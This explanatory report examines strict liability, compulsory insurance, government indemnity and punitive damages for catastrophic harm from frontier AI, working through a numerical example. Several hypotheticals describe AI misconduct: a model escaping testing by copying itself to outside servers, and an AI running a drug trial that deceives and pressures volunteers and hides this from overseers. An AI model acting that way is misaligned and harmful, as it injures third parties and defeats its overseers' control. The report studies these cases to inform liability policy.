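# Government Indemnity, Strict Liability and Mandatory Insurance for Catastrophic AI Harm

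## Why ordinary liability fails for the largest AI harms

A weakness of ordinary liability law is that a company can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Strict liability, mandatory insurance and government indemnity all address this weakness, and are legal ways to make AI developers answer for catastrophes their systems might cause. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Mandatory insurance requires a developer to hold liability cover of a set kind and size before it acts. Under government indemnity, the state promises to pay the developer's liabilities and may charge a fee for the promise.

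The debate mostly concerns companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and focuses more on harm to strangers than on harm to customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a model that copies itself onto outside servers while still in testing and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Developers have a commercial reason to keep customers safe, because customers who distrust a product can pay less for it or go elsewhere. The victims of a runaway model never bought anything, so the law has to give developers a reason to protect them.

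### How liability makes people careful

Tort law decides when someone who harms another person must compensate them. Economists value it mainly as a way to correct externalities, the costs that an activity imposes on outsiders. A factory that pays for its coal but not for the smoke damage next door will burn too much coal. If it must also pay for that damage, its accounts include the neighbours' losses.

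Courts use two main rules. Strict liability covers a few especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Negligence, which is far more common, makes an injurer pay only if it took less than reasonable care. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, analyses how each rule affects behaviour. He writes *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm. Society does best when the sum *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible, which happens when the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable injurer bears that whole sum, so it chooses the right amount of care. Negligence leads to the same amount of care because an injurer pays for the harm only if it falls short of the court's standard, which makes meeting the standard its cheapest option.

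Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of an activity. For a driver, care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, care includes testing and security, while activity includes how many large models it trains. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it will take on projects whose benefits are smaller than their expected harm. Shavell notes that negligence likewise fails to regulate any conduct that courts find hard to write into a standard, and gives research and development as an example. This is a problem for AI because much of the care one would want consists of research that nobody has done yet.

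If an insurer can observe a policyholder's care and price it, the premium equals *p*(*x*)*h* and the policyholder still gains by being careful. If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully covered policyholder pays the same premium however it behaves, so it takes less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss, so that the policyholder still has a reason to be careful.

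### The judgment-proof problem

So far the injurer could always pay *h*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when it cannot. A person with only $30,000 loses $30,000 whether the court judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000. Lawyers and economists call such a person judgment-proof, even though the person can pay part of the larger judgment.

If the injurer's assets, *y*, are less than the harm, *h*, the injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It stops spending on care when the last dollar reduces its own expected payments by one dollar. This is too little care, because each reduction in risk is worth only *y*/*h* as much to the injurer as to society as a whole. An injurer with very low assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

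Limited assets also lead injurers to undertake projects they shouldn't. A project is worth doing if its benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But an injurer who can lose only its assets, *y*, goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can't lose more than the $100 million.

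Such a company has little reason to buy insurance to cover the shortfall. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards the $70,000 they would never have paid. Shavell shows that an injurer who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and that even a risk-averse one buys none until its assets pass a critical level. This is the basic case for making insurance compulsory. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the problem in practice.

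### A running example

To compare the regimes, this report uses a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. These are round numbers, not estimates for any real company. Expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $100 million a year, which is 0.2% of its $50 billion in assets.

The developer has two precautions available. Precaution A halves the chance of the catastrophe, and Precaution B reduces everyday losses, which lead to small claims that the developer pays in full.

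| Per year | Precaution A | Precaution B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $300 million | $30 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Developer's own expected saving | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net gain to society | $700 million | $20 million |
| Net gain to the developer | –$250 million | $20 million |

The developer buys B and not A because buying A would lose it $250 million a year. Even a careful developer that knew precisely what A would achieve could make the same choice.

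Under strict liability the developer would need $300 billion at stake before A paid for itself, since 0.1% of $300 billion is the $300 million that A costs. Negligence does somewhat better, as Shavell's model predicts. If a court would treat A as the standard of reasonable care, buying it would free the developer from the whole $100 million of expected liability instead of half. That is still too little, but the threshold falls to $150 billion. (The court would have to know about A, of course, and know that it was worth the money.)

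The same numbers illustrate the other distortions. If a line of work earned the developer $500 million a year and benefited no one else, it would look well worth the $100 million in expected annual liability, even though its expected cost to the world is $2 billion a year. If anyone sold insurance for the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $2 billion a year, of which $1.9 billion would cover harm the developer could never have paid for.

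Trout takes a theoretical complication from the economist T. Randolph Beard. Limited assets make care slightly cheaper for a company, because the money it spends on care would otherwise go to victims if it went bankrupt. The rarer the accident, the less this matters. Here it lowers the effective price of A by about $300,000.

### Losses that nobody can cover

The share of the gap that insurance could fill depends on the size of the loss. Commercial insurers can cover some catastrophes, which *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) addresses. Larger ones are uninsurable because the possible losses exceed what private insurers will or can cover, though a government could still compensate the victims. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) addresses both these losses and existential ones, such as human extinction. After an existential catastrophe, no court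 can award damages and no victim can collect them, and Trout points out that governments are then judgment-proof too.

Trout's 2025 article finds that the largest single property and casualty policies, written for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several such policies, but Trout estimates that no firm can assemble more than $20 billion in coverage. This estimate is based on what insurers have sold so far, and a new kind of pool might raise the maximum. It would have to rise a long way, because $20 billion is 2% of the loss in the running example.

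Property and casualty insurers in the United States hold about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital beyond what they expect to owe. Their total coverage is much larger, perhaps $30 trillion to $45 trillion by Trout's rough estimate, but they can normally pay their claims because houses do not all burn down in the same year. No insurer would knowingly cover a trillion-dollar event, because it would use up nine-tenths of the surplus that also backs the country's home, car and business policies.

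Today's policies cover much less than even the $20 billion. Liability insurance probably covers most of the small harms that AI products now cause, but Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These are some of the main ways an AI system could cause catastrophic damage.

Liability for existential loss cannot deter a developer, however rich, if payment is due only afterwards. It can reduce existential risk only if the developer pays something beforehand, or if the precautions it takes against lesser disasters also reduce that risk. Trout expects the second effect wherever the two risks are correlated. Such a correlation is plausible for loss of control over a model, for example, but much less certain in general.

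### What the developers could pay

Trout asked whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many startups, such as Mistral and Cohere, probably could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a possible exception because it might raise the money from investors. It was unclear whether OpenAI could pay. It was valued at $300 billion but was losing billions a year, and its backers might have responded to a huge judgment by putting in more money or by pulling out.

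Both companies have grown a great deal since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion by early June (Your AI Reference, *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC*, 2026). Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*) when it took its first formal step towards a stock-market listing on 1 June (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026). On these figures, either company could probably find $20 billion.

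A high valuation does not guarantee that an AI company could pay a catastrophic judgment, because it does not represent money set aside for victims. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that Anthropic has deployed $126.8 billion of capital without yet producing any cumulative free cash flow. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* counts more than $180 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and notes that no public document yet contains audited figures. Stoculator's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, which relays press reports, says that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit, about $559 million, in the quarter ending in June 2026, and that OpenAI was projected to lose about $14 billion over the year. A disaster big enough to produce such a judgment would also frighten off the investors from whom the company hoped to raise the money.

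A harm of $1 trillion would exceed the entire valuation of OpenAI or Anthropic in those funding rounds, so the doubts about cash hardly matter. It would also exceed the net assets of the largest technology companies, though with market values in the low trillions, they could arguably pay.

Trout came to think that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, which surprised him and went against his own earlier papers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so the finding is not convenient for him. In the standard model, a company cares only about the money it has now. The model leaves out future profits and the race for market share, and he thinks the race does more to crowd out work on rare disasters. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident.

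His objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the running example. If the developer also expected a catastrophe to wipe out $250 billion of future profits, it would have $300 billion at stake and A would just break even. In the example, therefore, the $50 billion is assumed to be everything the developer can lose. But Trout tested a $20 billion judgment, the most that insurers could cover. We can infer little from his conclusion about harms fifty times as large, where a developer can still destroy far more than it can lose.

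### Two yardsticks

Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks claims that a government indemnity with risk-based fees gives developers a clearer signal and arguably makes better use of private information. These are the criteria for comparing the regimes.

Private information is what a developer knows about its own risks that courts, insurers and the state do not, such as the results of unpublished tests or the near-failures of a security system. A regime uses this information well if it affects which precautions the developer takes and what the developer pays. In the running example, the developer may have excellent evidence that A would halve the risk, but under ordinary liability it has no reason to act on that evidence or share it.

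A signal is the change in a developer's expected payments when it reduces a particular risk. The signal is clear when the developer can tell in advance which reductions will save it money, and when the saving is close to the harm avoided. For B, the developer saves $50 million by preventing $50 million of expected harm, so the signal is exact. For A, it saves $50 million by preventing $1 billion of expected harm, so the signal is a twentieth of what it should be.

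A regime can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A flat yearly fee for every large model would be easy to predict, but it would not use anything the developer knows and would not fall if the developer bought A. A lawsuit might reveal every internal test result, but years too late to guide the engineers' choice.

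## Strict liability: paying for harm without proof of fault

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the developer's system caused the harm and that the developer took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only causation. This difference affects what courts must determine, what developers must disclose, and which of their decisions cost them money.

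### What a court must find out

In a negligence case, the court has to work out which precautions the developer could have taken, what each would have cost and how much risk it would have removed. Judges and juries rely on expert witnesses and industry standards for this. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice, so voluntary AI safety standards already have legal force. A developer can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors skip the same test. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that many leading AI researchers have close ties to AI companies, which may make expert evidence less reliable.

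Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. It still has to establish causation, which may be difficult. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Suppose precaution B from the running example is a technique that the developer invented last month and has told nobody about. No court would call the developer careless for leaving it out, so under negligence the developer would spend $30 million a year on B and might save nothing. Under strict liability the developer pays for everyday losses however careful it was, so it would adopt B to save $50 million.

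Under negligence, a careful developer also doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes, so it has no financial reason to limit its activity. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm, but the developer in the running example could afford only a twentieth of the cost.

### What a developer must reveal

Negligence suits tend to reveal more about a company's conduct than strict liability suits would. The victim has to show what the developer did wrong, so the victim's lawyers look for test results, internal warnings and decisions to cut corners. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If lawyers could win without proving fault, they would have less reason to look for this kind of evidence.

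Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), takes this advantage seriously because some studies find that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they have to pay. But he doubts that strict liability would lose much of it. Juries award more when a defendant has behaved badly, so lawyers would still look for evidence of misconduct.

Before anyone sues, negligence liability can have the opposite effect. A developer that investigates a danger and writes it down may be creating evidence against itself, so it has a reason not to look. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for some risks partly because a record of what the developer knew can't be used to prove fault if fault doesn't matter. But Ramakrishnan notes that the record may still help a victim prove causation, or persuade a jury to add punitive damages, which are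 payments beyond the victim's loss. He concludes that liability of any kind discourages developers from studying and disclosing new risks.

### Acting on knowledge without sharing it

The alternative to liability is often regulation, in which the state sets safety rules in advance. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. On the first point, liability has the advantage when the injurer knows more than the state, because the injurer can act on that knowledge without convincing anyone else.

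Suppose two developers each have a 0.2% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and, unlike the developer in the running example, could pay for all of it. Precaution A would halve the first developer's risk but wouldn't reduce the second's, because its systems work differently. A regulator that can't tell them apart has to require A from both or from neither. Requiring it from both costs $600 million a year and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $400 million. Under strict liability, the first developer buys A and the second doesn't, without either having to show anyone its test results, and the net gain is $700 million.

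This is an advantage, but the state, the insurers and the other developers learn nothing from it. It also depends on the developer's beliefs being right. If the first developer thought its risk was a tenth of the true figure, it would value A at $100 million and refuse to pay $300 million for it, however rich it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that, under liability alone, the companies that release models most eagerly may be those that have most underestimated the danger.

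Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), describes a trade-off between liability and regulation. Regulators set the wrong level of care because they don't know each party's risk, and liability produces too little care because some injurers escape suit or can't pay in full. Either may work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one alone. The first of Shavell's four points favors liability for frontier AI, because developers know much more than the state about the risks. The second weakens that case considerably, because developers could not pay for a catastrophe.

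### The case for strict liability

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These activities are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that developing frontier AI should count as one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that negligence cases usually have a narrow scope. If a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects negligence cases about AI to be similarly narrow. A developer that runs all the standard safety tests would probably escape liability for a massive scam carried out with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards could fail.

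That gap matters more in AI than in driving because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still create an enormous risk. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that only strict liability rewards a company for finding safety measures beyond established practice. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to delay releasing a system. Weil said in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a company unsure of a system's safety should hold it back, perhaps for six months, until better tools for inspecting models arrive.

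A related argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. People who have never used a model can do little to protect themselves from it, and regulators can't match the leading companies' expertise. The developer chooses how to train the model, how to test it and whether to release it. The argument is convincing when a model escapes during testing, but less so when someone else changes the model later. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient then gets the wrong diagnosis, the university was probably in the best position to prevent it.

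Strict liability should also reduce argument in court about fault. Weil thinks this makes it easier to apply than negligence, since juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where that is still unsettled. Ramakrishnan would get much of the same benefit by changing negligence law so that a jury could infer carelessness from a plain malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a child's suicide. The developer could still try to prove that it had been careful.

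### Objections to strict liability

Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil exaggerates how narrow negligence is. Releasing a model can itself be negligent, and courts have applied the same reasoning to other products. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

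He is probably right that a court could rule on a developer's decision to release a model. It is less clear how often courts would do so, and he accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims because they think the question is too big for them. That uncertainty matters to a developer deciding what to spend on safety this year. Under strict liability, the developer would know that it has to pay if its model causes harm.

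His main objection is that developers would bear all the costs of their models while other people enjoyed many of the benefits. For example, a model might teach programming so well that one student learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency. A strictly liable developer might have to pay for the theft, but it would earn nothing extra for the thousands of students who found honest jobs. The developer might then make the model refuse to teach anything that a criminal could use.

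Weil would deal with this by subsidising the useful work. Shavell reaches the same conclusion in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the developer treats any particular request, because the developer could take the money and still have the model refuse. To prevent that, the government would have to pay for specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which would be very difficult to administer.

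One compromise is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. If the ability to attack a power grid counts, the ability to find flaws in complicated software might too, and defenders need that ability. His objection is strong for useful capabilities that some people will abuse, but much weaker for a model that breaks out of a test environment, because nobody benefits from the escape.

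Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off by making them pay for insurance twice. Someone with health insurance has already paid for cover against a hospital bill. If the developer is liable for the same bill, it buys liability insurance and passes the cost on in its prices. Strict liability would greatly increase the number of injuries insured twice. Even if it made products safer, the extra safety might be worth less to customers than the extra insurance cost.

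This argument is serious for everyday injuries to customers, but it is weaker when the victims never bought the product, since they don't pay its price. It also assumes that victims have their own insurance, which may be worth little if a catastrophe bankrupts their insurers too.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They think tort law should fill the gap until proper regulation exists, and support it afterwards. They note that tort cases take years and usually settle before a court has clarified the law, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because the total seems unfair. They also point to the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant doesn't have enough money to pay the damages it owes.

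They still see important uses for liability. It can adapt to cases that no regulator foresaw, and industry may find it harder to influence courts across fifty states than to influence one agency. It also gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. They consider the best mix of strict liability and negligence an open question.

Weil puts liability at the centre of his approach because, he argues, AI developers create risks for other people without paying for them. Governments can tax each ton of carbon because they know roughly how much damage it does. Nobody can price an AI company's individual decisions this way, but it should often be possible to trace the resulting harm to a particular system. Weil would therefore charge the company for the harm and let it work out how to prevent it. He argues that regulators would have to judge the same risks earlier and with less information.

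Weil agrees with the other side that ordinary strict liability, which compensates victims after the event, can't deter a catastrophe too large to pay for. To deter one, he would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. He wants legislatures to set these rules because courts would be too slow. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), which announced a talk he gave at Harvard that February, lists the same three parts.

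The main dispute is whether those additions can work well enough for regulation to be secondary. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) admits that they might not if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first. He also accepts that liability does little to fund safety research that every company can use, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Ramakrishnan has since become more pessimistic about relying on lawsuits. His 2026 article calls for urgent regulation, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers investigate their risks.

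### Why strict liability does not buy Precaution A

In the running example, even if every victim won immediately and without legal costs, a strictly liable developer would still lose $250 million a year by buying A, because it has only $50 billion to lose.

Strict liability gives a developer even less reason to take precautions that would make a catastrophe smaller. A shutdown system that limited the damage to $200 billion instead of $1 trillion would prevent $1.6 billion of expected harm a year. But the developer would lose its $50 billion in either case, so the system would save it nothing.

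Ramakrishnan uses this problem to defend negligence, because a careful developer can hope to escape liability altogether. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It has three possible safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Annual chance of catastrophe | Company's total expected cost under strict liability | Total expected cost to society |
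|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme. Negligence does better if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the company could then spend $50 million to escape liability. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own numbers that incentive is too small. The comprehensive programme costs $200 million, and escaping liability can't be worth more than the $100 million the company expects to lose with no programme. The developer in the running example is in the same position with A.

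Strict liability may also encourage large companies to hand hazardous work to small, separate firms, which may have little money or no longer exist when victims sue. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied this response to dangers that cause disease many years after exposure. It compared the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors with changes in liability rules in the early 1970s, and found evidence that companies were splitting off hazardous work.

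An increase in small firms doesn't prove that companies were avoiding liability, since new rules can change who competes in an industry even if every firm can pay for the harm it causes. A later paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compares American states that introduced strict liability for hazardous waste at different times. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

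Both findings fit the theory. Strict liability makes companies more careful about harms they can pay for, and gives some of them a reason to move activities that could cause larger harms into separate companies. An AI company would struggle to hand the training of a frontier model to a tiny firm, because training costs so much. It could more easily put a risky product or service in a subsidiary with few assets.

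### The law in late 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Courts would have to stretch the doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to cover them. They have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes any activity in common use. Frontier AI may be uncommon now, but it will look less so as more companies build powerful models. Shavell thinks the exclusion is a mistake because it exempts common dangers such as hunting and construction.

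Product liability is another possible route, and some of its rules are strict. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after using a chatbot, and the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026. Product liability generally requires someone to sell or distribute a product, so it would not cover a model that escapes while the developer is still using it internally. Ramakrishnan reports that the first known escape of this kind has happened.

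Recent state laws change some liability rules for AI. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously. Its SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York have also passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but these laws don't make developers strictly liable for a catastrophe. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

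Other proposals would protect developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of conditional protection like this, known as a safe harbour, because a developer that has met the conditions has less reason to do more. In the running example, if certification required B but not A, a certified developer could lose even the small incentive it now has to buy A.

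The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect, or that it caused the harm, if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive covers people but not businesses, so a company could not claim under it if an AI system wrecked its factory or power station.

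A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sued for negligence by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules therefore still depend on each member state's negligence laws.

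## Punitive damages after near misses

In the running example, the developer can expect to cause $2 billion of harm a year, but strict liability charges it for only $100 million. The other $1.9 billion comes from the part of a catastrophe's harm that the developer could not pay for. Weil wants to collect that money earlier, after smaller accidents that leave the developer solvent. His full article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls this pulling the liability forward.

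Weil usually explains the idea with a drug trial. A company puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky new drug. When the system can't find enough volunteers, it lies to people and pressures them into taking part, and it hides this from its overseers. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for the illness. But the company has also released a system that will deceive people to reach its goals, and it could not have been confident that the harm would be so small. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the much worse outcomes that the company risked. This is a near miss because the harm is small enough for the company to pay for but could have been catastrophic.

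In Weil's example, each of 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### An older argument about escaping liability

The reasoning comes from a simpler problem, in which injurers sometimes escape liability. Suppose a factory does $1 million of damage every time it dumps waste, but its victims trace the waste to it only one time in four. If it pays $1 million each time it is caught, it expects to pay only $250,000 per dumping, which is too little to deter it. A court can correct this by setting damages at $4 million, the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should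 ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

A bankrupt developer also escapes liability for most of the harm it causes, so Weil applies the same logic to it. The large difference is that the factory did dump waste on the other three occasions, while Weil's developer would pay for a catastrophe that has not happened and probably never will. The incentive is the same, since a developer that expects to pay for a risk will try to reduce it, but judges may find it harder to accept damages for harm that never occurred.

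### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages, *S*, that each victim should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from outcomes too large to pay for, judged at the time the developer decided to train or release the system. Calculating *N* requires a cut-off between payable and unpayable harm. Weil's article put the cut-off at $1 trillion, although he told AXRP that insurance policies seem to stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low cut-off and raise it for any developer that proves it has more cover. In the running example, the cut-off is the developer's $50 billion in assets, which makes *N* $1.9 billion a year.

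*CP* is the victim's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total payable harm that the developer could expect to cause. Dividing *CP* by *CT* gives the victim's share.

*EP* measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average *EP* across all the payable harms.

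Suppose a system causes $50 million of harm by deceiving people and another $50 million through ordinary factual mistakes. Preventing deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so *EP* is 1 for the victims of deception. It is 0.2 for the other victims, which makes the average 0.6. If the court divides $1.9 billion among them, the victims of deception receive about $1.58 billion and the others about $320 million. The developer therefore has much more reason to prevent deception. But the weight depends only on how each harm's *EP* compares with the average. If every payable harm had an *EP* of 0.2, that ratio would be 1 for everyone and the total would still be $1.9 billion.

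The size of the award also depends on how the court measures *CT*. Weil defines it as expected harm but then suggests that a court could simply add up the harm the system actually did. The victims' shares would then add up to one and they would receive *N* between them, which is too little if near misses are uncommon. A developer that faces a $1.9 billion award in one year out of ten expects to pay $190 million a year, a tenth of the risk it creates. If the court uses expected harm instead, a 10% chance of a $100 million accident makes *CT* $10 million. An actual $100 million accident is ten times that, so the formula produces ten times *N*, or $19 billion. Under the drug-trial figures, which share out exactly $2 billion, the company pays for the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen.

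### How common near misses have to be

The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be. If the developer in the running example has a near miss in 10% of years, the punitive damages for each one must be $19 billion, or 190 times a $100 million compensatory award. The developer could pay that, but if it has a near miss in only 2% of years, the punitive damages for each must be $95 billion, which is more than it owns.

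Weil gave a rule of thumb for this in *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as anyone could pay for, near misses have to be ten times as likely as the catastrophe. In the running example the ratio is 20, so near misses have to occur in about 4% of years. He added that rarer near misses might still be enough if the precautions are cheap.

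Precaution A, which costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe, shows when that is true. The table assumes that courts estimate every risk correctly, and it leaves out compensatory awards, which are small by comparison.

| Chance of a near miss each year | Punitive award needed | Developer's saving if A halves only the catastrophe risk | Developer's saving if A also halves near misses |
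|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2% | $95 billion | $100 million | $550 million |
| 1% | $190 billion | $50 million | $300 million |

When near misses occur in 10% of years, A saves the developer $1 billion, which equals the harm it prevents. Under every version of ordinary liability in the running example, A saves the developer far less. If near misses occur in only 2% of years, any near miss would cost the developer nearly everything it owns, with or without A. Reducing the risk of catastrophe therefore hardly lowers the damages the developer pays, and A is worth buying only if it also makes near misses less frequent. At 1% of years, the developer only breaks even on A, even if A reduces both the risk of catastrophe and the frequency of near misses.

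### The constitutional limit

Trout has four objections to the proposal. One is that nobody has used punitive damages this way before, and that doing so might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how harshly courts can punish a defendant. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim over a car accident. It owed $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court overturned the award. It set no fixed ceiling, but it said that few awards would satisfy due process if the punitive part was ten or more times the compensatory part. As FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* explains, the Court also suggested that the limit could be as low as one to one when the compensatory award is already substantial.

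In Weil's drug trial, punitive damages are 200 times compensatory damages. Limiting the ratio to nine to one would cap the punitive award in the running example at $900 million. With near misses in 10% of years, the developer would expect to pay $90 million a year in punitive damages instead of $1.9 billion. Buying A would save it $95 million in all, less than a third of what A costs.

The Court allows punitive damages to be compared with potential as well as actual harm, but it refers to potential harm to the plaintiff. A hundred trial participants would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

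State law is another obstacle because it usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, and other scholars agree. Calandrillo (2012), a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that the requirement has no justification if punitive damages are meant to deter, since a defendant can escape liability without having behaved outrageously. Courts have known of this argument for decades, but Weil admitted on AXRP that they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is, and that he did not expect courts to follow him.

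Weil puts more hope in legislation. A state could abolish the malice requirement by statute, which would meet the Court's concern that defendants should have fair notice of how severely a state may punish them. This might not be enough, because the Court also objected to the ratio itself, and a state legislature can't override the Constitution. Weil concedes that statutes on tort law nearly always make it harder to sue. He thinks AI might be an exception if politicians were already considering a ban on training large models, since making companies pay for their risks would then look moderate.

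Trout also worries that the change would affect all of tort law. Weil agrees that courts could not easily limit it to AI, but he expects little disruption because detailed regulation has already displaced lawsuits for many other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear accidents.

### What a jury would have to estimate

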